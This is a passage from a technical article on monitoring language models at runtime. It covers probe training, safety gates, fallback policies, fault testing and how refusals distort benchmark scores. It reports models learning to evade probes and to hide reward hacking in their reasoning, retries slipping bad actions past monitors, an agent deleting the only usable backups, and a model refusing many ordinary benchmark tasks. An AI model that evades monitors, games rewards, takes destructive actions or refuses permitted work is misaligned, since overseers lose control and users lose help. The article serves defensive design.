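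With the probe, the model first learned forms of cheating that the probe missed. Later its activations changed, so that the probe scored the same text lower than it had before training. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% over three of the training runs, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second monitor out of training is therefore sensible, but its verdict can't replace human labels.

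A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would prevent cheating. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to exploit.

The same experiments also suggest ways to reduce the problem. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the probe's scores no longer drifted. The model still learned forms of cheating that the probe missed, though. In a medical chat task, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and an ordinary probe penalty did nothing to stop it. Dropping flagged answers, lowering the alarm threshold and using easier questions reduced this behaviour by about 22 percentage points, to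 the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Larger models may behave differently.

How the score enters training seems to matter as well. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two methods. The first adjusts the model's weights directly to lower the monitor's score. After this training, the monitor used in each run flagged none of the bad responses in a test set. The second uses the score only to change the model's reward, and the monitors still flagged nearly all of the bad responses. Wong and colleagues saw the probe's scores drift even with penalties in the reward, so the second method isn't reliably safe.

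Some evidence also suggests that training against probes can work if developers keep refitting them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) finds that a model quickly learns to evade a fixed probe while its behaviour stays bad. The researchers therefore refitted the probe after every update to the model. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. After this training, new probes could still separate honest from dishonest text almost perfectly.

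The same method had odd side effects when the researchers used it to reduce harmful answers. The models hardly ever refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Many other answers were garbled. Penalising bad text with a probe doesn't teach the model what a good answer looks like. The researchers also tested the new probes on a fixed set of examples, which doesn't show that the probes would catch any harmful answers the trained model still writes.

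Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, also uses probe scores as training rewards to reduce made-up facts.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor that read its written reasoning. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict, without using any feedback from the monitor. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, with false alarms at 3.9%.

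Teams should test the monitor again even after training that didn't use it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on faulty rewards, and a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating.

The Neural Simplex rover's network also trains on flagged cases, but its flags come from a simulation of how the rover moves. To avoid a penalty, the network has to propose commands that leave enough room to brake, assuming the simulation is accurate. It can't avoid one just by changing its activations.

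### When a safety case survives a model update

Developers replace language models often, and they would like to keep the same safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when the argument can rest entirely on the gate, the component that decides which proposed actions may run. In their terms, the primary model is the "generator". Three conditions are enough:

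- **A sound set.** Before each decision, the gate works out a set of allowed actions, and every action in it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over.
- **A certified fallback.** Engineers have shown in advance that the system stays safe as long as it runs only such actions or switches to the fallback in time.
- **No bypass.** The primary model can act only through the gate, and it can't loosen the check, for example by reporting that it is very confident.

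If the set at step t contains an unsafe action with probability at most αₜ, and the argument about the fallback fails with probability at most η, then

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + η.

With 200 steps, an α of one in 100,000 per step and an η of 0.1%, the risk is at most 0.3%. The formula doesn't include the primary model, so developers can retrain it or replace it halfway through a task, and the bound holds even if the new model is actively trying to cause harm. The gate will block more proposals from a worse model, which makes the system less useful but no less safe.

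Many monitors check one proposal at a time, so letting an agent retry after a block raises the chance that a bad action runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly passes 5% of bad actions. If an agent proposes ten bad actions in turn and the software runs the first one that passes, the chance that a bad action runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, it is about 92%. This can happen even if the agent has no intent to deceive. These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent. Even if they aren't, the risk from k proposals is at most k times 5%, so a limit of three proposals keeps it to at most 15%.

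A spending limit avoids the problem because it defines in advance which payments are allowed. No payment over the limit will go through, however many times an agent tries.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for cases where the gate can't see everything that matters. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let β be the chance that the gate blocks it when it is safe, α the chance that the gate's set contains an unsafe action in the other situation, and δ how well the gate's information distinguishes the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

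α + β + δ ≥ 1.

A security engineer and a criminal may send exactly the same request, which makes δ zero if the gate's only input is the text. A gate that helps 95% of the engineers will then help at least 95% of the criminals, however good its classifier is. The designers can verify users beforehand to rule out the dangerous situation, offer only help that would be safe in both situations, or use the fallback. They can also gather more information before deciding. In the medicines case, asking what else the user takes would raise δ.

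For most language model systems, an update to the primary model therefore still requires new tests:

| Gate | What it relies on | After an update to the primary model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Payment records | The safety argument still holds |
| Text classifier or language model judge | Text from the primary model | Measure its error rates again |
| Probe | Activations of the primary model | Refit it, then measure its error rates again |

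The fallback needs new tests too if it reads the primary model's unfinished answers, because a new model will leave different mistakes in them.

Even the spending limit covers only the actions that pass through it. The proof by Wan and colleagues assumes that every action goes through a single gate, but agents often have several tools. For example, an agent that the limit stops from paying a supplier $20,000 might still email the supplier a promise to pay.

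## Putting a response policy together and testing it

Designers of a response policy should start by listing the harms they want to prevent. If they leave one out, a spending limit might block an agent's payments but still let it promise money by email. They should set the alarm threshold later, because it depends on how well the available responses work.

### The design procedure

1. List the harms and the commit point for each.
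2. Set the time budget. Apply the timing condition to slow cases, and hold the output for longer if they don't meet it.
3. List the available responses and measure each on real flagged cases. The team needs to know how many bad cases each response rescues, how many good ones it breaks, how long it takes and how often it is unavailable.
4. Choose the thresholds by applying the cost rule to those measurements. One monitor may need several, such as one for text in a buffer and another for text on the screen.
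5. Put the responses in order and choose a final default. A failed response still uses up time, so there may be room for only one or two attempts. The default has to work when everything else is down, so it shouldn't need a language model.
6. Decide what returns control to the primary model: a test, a time limit, a new question or a person.

The result fits into a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and has fixed rules for moving between them:

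```
NORMAL
    release each piece of output that passes the monitor
    if a score is too high, or doesn't arrive in time: go to HOLD

HOLD
    release nothing, and send the case to the second check
    if the check clears it in time, and cleared cases
        are safe enough to release: go to NORMAL
    otherwise: go to RESPOND

RESPOND
    add 1 to the flag count; if it is over the limit: go to DEFAULT
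    for each response on the list, in order:
        skip it if it is unavailable or can't finish in time
        run it, and check the result
        if the result passes: release it and go to FALLBACK
    if no result passes: go to DEFAULT

FALLBACK
    keep the fallback in charge, and keep checking its output
    if its output fails the check: go to DEFAULT
    if the return condition is met: go to NORMAL

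DEFAULT
    carry out the prepared ending, tell the user, and log the case
    stay here until a person resets the system
```

A missing score counts as a flag, so the system fails closed if the monitor crashes. Each wait has a deadline, so designers can add up the deadlines to find the longest a user might wait.

### Two designs with the same monitor

Suppose one team runs a medical chat assistant, and another runs a coding agent that can change a company's live systems. The numbers here are invented. For both the assistant and the agent, one output in 100 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so about 31% of flags are correct.

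The table shows the harm that results from each response in a bad case and in a good one, and the expected harm when p is 31%. One unit of harm is a minor nuisance to one person.

| Response | Medical: bad / good | Medical: expected | Agent: bad / good | Agent: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 / 0 | 31 | 1,000 / 0 | 310 |
| Try the same model again | 60 / 1 | 19 | 300 / 1 | 94 |
| Hand over to another model | 15 / 3 | **7** | 400 / 5 | 127 |
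| Stop | 20 / 8 | 12 | 60 / 40 | 46 |
| Hold and call a person | 25 / 20 | 22 | 20 / 6 | **10** |

The medical assistant should hand over to a fallback model that only quotes entries from a database of drug interactions, so its answers are usually right, if less helpful. A pharmacist would know more but takes ten minutes to reply, and many users would leave before then.

The coding agent should call an engineer. A second model would take over a half-finished task and read the same misleading files, and stopping might leave a database only partly moved. Calling an engineer takes ten minutes, but the command can wait that long.

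The two teams should also treat a second check differently. Suppose it confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Of the 193 or so flagged outputs that it clears, four or five are harmful, which is 2.3%. Under the cost rule, the medical assistant should hand over when the risk is above 3/(3 + 100 − 15), or 3.4%, so it can release the answers that the check clears. The agent should call an engineer when the risk is above 6/(6 + 1,000 − 20), or 0.6%, so a flagged command that nobody can undo should go to an engineer even if the second check clears it.

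If the software has a tested way to undo a command, the loss from running a bad one might fall from 1,000 to 50. The threshold then rises to 17%, and the agent can run the commands the check clears. If a fifth of the flagged commands are irreversible, the engineers see about 134 flagged commands instead of all 288.

The coding agent also has time for a slower second check. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one for agents that manage cloud systems. In the paper's example, an agent has to free up disk space and deletes "/backups/active/", a folder that holds the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission and the command is valid, so ordinary access controls allow the deletion.

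Their system sends each proposed change to two to seven language models with different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and some roles have a veto. The median check took 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. In chat, a model generating 80 tokens a second could write about 330 tokens in 4.12 seconds, but a delay of that length hardly matters before a database change.

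When one model reviewed its own plan, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a panel of identical small models approved 21.0%. The mixed panel approved 0.3%, about two of 600 trials, and rejected 3.1% of the safe changes. When He and Yu simulated a mixed panel whose members all made the same mistakes, it approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes. They generated the test cases from templates, so a real company's systems may be harder to judge.

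With these choices, the same state machine gets quite different settings:

| Setting | Medical chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the software holds | The next sentence | Every command that changes a live system |
| Deadline for the second check | 0.4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| First response | Model limited to the drug database | An engineer |
| Final default | Fixed message with a pharmacist referral and an emergency number | Cancel the command, run the prepared clean-up, alert the engineer on call |
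| Return to the primary model | At the next question, if a hidden draft passes the monitor | After the engineer decides, for that command only |
| Flag limit | Three in a conversation | Three in a task |

The medical team allows three seconds for the whole response. The check takes 0.4 seconds, the switch 0.1 and the fallback's first sentence 1.8, for a total of 2.3. Retrying the primary model first would add 1.5 seconds and exceed the limit, so the policy goes straight to the fallback.

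The primary model can resume with the next question because a wrong fact about one drug may not affect an answer about another. The engineer's approval covers only one command because the next one might delete something the engineer hasn't checked.

### Testing the whole system

In the medical design, about 27 of the 100 harmful answers in every 10,000 get through, even though the monitor catches 90% of them. The monitor misses 10, the second check wrongly clears four or five, and the fallback gets about 13 wrong. The team should therefore measure how many harmful answers reach users, along with how many good answers the system spoils, how long users wait and how much staff time it takes.

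The safest way to start is with a shadow run, in which the software computes every flag and chooses every response but changes nothing that users see, as in Anthropic's test of its weapons classifiers. This shows how many cases would reach the fallback and how long each check takes on real traffic. The fallback can also generate answers that users don't see, so that reviewers can compare them with the ones users received. Any existing safeguards should stay on during the run, since the new one does not yet protect anyone.

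A shadow run is realistic only up to the first flag in each conversation, because after a real intervention the user would have seen a different answer and might have replied differently. The team can then switch the policy on for a small random share of users. If the medical assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, 1% of them would produce only about 29 flags a day, nine of them correct. It could take months to see enough of the rare, severe cases.

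Replaying saved cases is quicker. The team restores the conversation or a copy of the agent's files to the moment of each flag, tries every response, and counts how many bad outcomes each response fixes and how many good ones it spoils. Suppose the team replays 300 flagged medical answers, 94 of them bad, and the fallback fails on 14 of the 94. Its true failure rate could plausibly be from 9% to 24%. Even at 24%, handing over to the fallback would have an expected loss below 10, compared with 12 for stopping, so it would still be the better choice. The team should keep some cases aside for a final test, because a policy tuned on the replayed cases will look better on them than on new ones.

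Real traffic may contain few breakdowns, so the team should also cause some deliberately:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Late flag | Delay every score by two seconds | The text stays in the buffer until the deadline, then the response starts |
| Dead monitor | Shut it down, or make it return 0.1 for everything | The software stops releasing unchecked output and alerts the team |
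| Overloaded fallback | Send it twice as many cases as it can handle | The surplus cases get the final default within the time limit |
| Corrupted context | Put a wrong dose in the partial answer, or a false result in the agent's log | The fallback corrects the error or the check rejects its output |

A monitor that returns 0.1 for everything is more dangerous than one that crashes, because nothing appears to be wrong. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, ran into a similar fault while reading probabilities from language models. Their software could detect a faulty server that gave every option nearly the same probability, but until they added another test, it missed one that gave all the probability to a single option. A simple safeguard is to send the monitor a known bad example every minute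 and raise an alert if the monitor doesn't flag it.

The team should also test faults together. If the monitor fails and the policy treats every missing score as a flag, all of the day's traffic goes to a fallback sized for about 1% of it, and nearly every user gets the fixed message. Preventing this might alone justify the cost of a spare monitor.

Blocking an action also affects what an agent does next, so tests need to follow the task to its end. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents with and without strict limits on network access, files and privileges. Each run started only after a program confirmed that every limit was in force. All 12 agents completed fewer tasks under the limits and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell by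 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. Most of the additional failures came from agents running out of time or reaching a wrong solution, not from stopping early.

### Benchmark scores when a fallback answers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers found that some of the answers they were scoring came from Opus 4.8. One of the tests was *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which is built from projects that professionals had already completed. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another. Programs check most of the results, and an agent passes a task only if it earns full credit.

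*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports these pass rates for Fable 5 in Claude Code:

| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 did all the work | 22.8% |
| The safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| All tasks | 22.0% |

The classifiers mostly diverted scientific tasks that resembled biology or cybersecurity, which may be harder or easier than the rest for any model. The 5.2-point difference in success rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of diverting a task. Sun and colleagues found large differences between fields, with average scores of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and below 25% in education. Long tasks also contain more requests that could trigger a flag, and they may be harder for other reasons.

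Fable 5 did part of the work on some diverted tasks, so 17.6% isn't a score for Opus 4.8 either. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of all the tasks, but that average covers a different mix. A fair comparison would use the same diverted tasks to test Opus 4.8 alone, Fable 5 with its fallback, and Fable 5 without the classifiers.

The diverted group was also small. The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the three pass rates are consistent only if the diverted group was about 15% of all tasks. On the benchmark's 152 public tasks, that would be about 23 tasks, four of them passed, so one more pass would have raised the group's pass rate by more than four points.

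Scores can change a lot depending on how testers count refusals. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The first score applies to customers who have Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and the second to customers who don't.

Some testers instead leave refused questions out. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, without a fallback. Fable 5 correctly answered 96.6% of the questions it accepted, but only 79.7% of the full set, because it refused 222 of 1,273. Most of the refused questions were easy for other models. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions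 that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. These counts imply that using Opus 4.8 as the fallback would have given a score between 94% and 97%, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8 alone.

On a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases, which left only six answers to score. Accuracy on answered questions means little unless the refusal rate is reported with it, just as risk needs to be reported with coverage.

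A new monitor can change a test score even if the primary model stays the same. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, compared Fable 5's scores before and after it returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. On coding tasks, the score fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involved debugging a live system from its logs, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a separate test of office work, the score hardly changed (43.6% to 43.3%). Published results should therefore include the test date and, where possible, the monitor version.

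Refusals still distort scores for newer models. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate an agent's environment, found that Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items, nearly always on cybersecurity grounds. The model scored 44.9% on the items it answered, or about 26% across all items.

### Recording the handover and judging the action

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a tool for testing language models, Inspect, which can now record these handovers. According to *Fallbacks*, a page of UK AISI's documentation for the tool, testers can turn on Anthropic's fallback for a Claude model. Inspect then records which model wrote each output, which model the tester requested and how many requests the fallback served. A marker in the text shows where the handover happened. Inspect also totals the handovers for each test item, including those from sticky routing. Testers therefore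 no longer have to search log files, as they did in June, to separate the items that Fable 5 completed alone from the rest.

Without a fallback, a refused item usually scores zero, just like a wrong answer, unless the tester sets Inspect to report refusals as errors. When a fallback answers, the record doesn't include the reason for the refusal, because Anthropic's system doesn't provide it. A tester can count the handovers but can't tell which were about biology and which were about cybersecurity. A team that builds its own response policy should log the reason for every flag, along with the score and the response.

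Most benchmarks also give no credit for stopping at the right moment. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for language models that advise industrial plant operators. The test scores the model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. A model might correctly recognise that a reactor is losing its cooling but recommend a step that the operator has no authority to take. The agent in the backup example also made a correct diagnosis, that the disk was nearly full.

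The software checks each proposal in five stages:

1. Is the record of the proposal complete and valid?
2. Does current, reliable evidence support it?
3. Does the model understand the hazard well enough to justify the action?
4. Do the model's authority and the plant's procedures allow it?
5. Would the plant stay safe, according to a simulation or a set of rules?

A proposal that fails any stage gets no overall score, so usefulness or a good explanation can't make up for an unsafe action. Only proposals that pass all five stages are ranked by usefulness. Rechecking a reading, waiting and calling a person all count as valid actions, and in one case about a distillation column, calling a person is the only correct choice.

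Misra and colleagues have so far published two simulated plants and no results for any model. People still have to write the rules for each plant. Their scoring would suit the coding agent well. The team could give full credit for holding a command when the evidence is doubtful, and no credit for a quick fix that deletes the backups.

### The responses compared

In this table, "reversible" means that the system can easily go back to the primary model's original output if the flag was false.

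| Response | Speed | Reversible? | Main failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the output | Milliseconds | Yes | Leaves a misleading fragment or a half-finished task | Gaining time for a slower check |
| Backtrack | About a second | Yes for buffered text, often not for actions | The model repeats the error | One bad passage in a good answer |
| Resample | A second or more per try | Yes, if the software keeps the first draft | The monitor misses the same errors each time | Mistakes that the model makes only sometimes |
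| Steer | Almost immediate | Only by rewriting the steered text | Spoils good answers and can mislead a probe | Changing behaviour, not supplying missing facts |
| Refuse or stop | Almost immediate | Yes before any output, often not during a task | Gives harmless users nothing | The final default |
| Hand over to another model | Seconds | Yes, if the software keeps the first draft | The fallback shares the error or is overloaded | Risks that a different model really reduces |
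| Call a person | Minutes or longer | Yes, while the action waits | The reviewer approves without enough attention | Irreversible actions and questions of authority |
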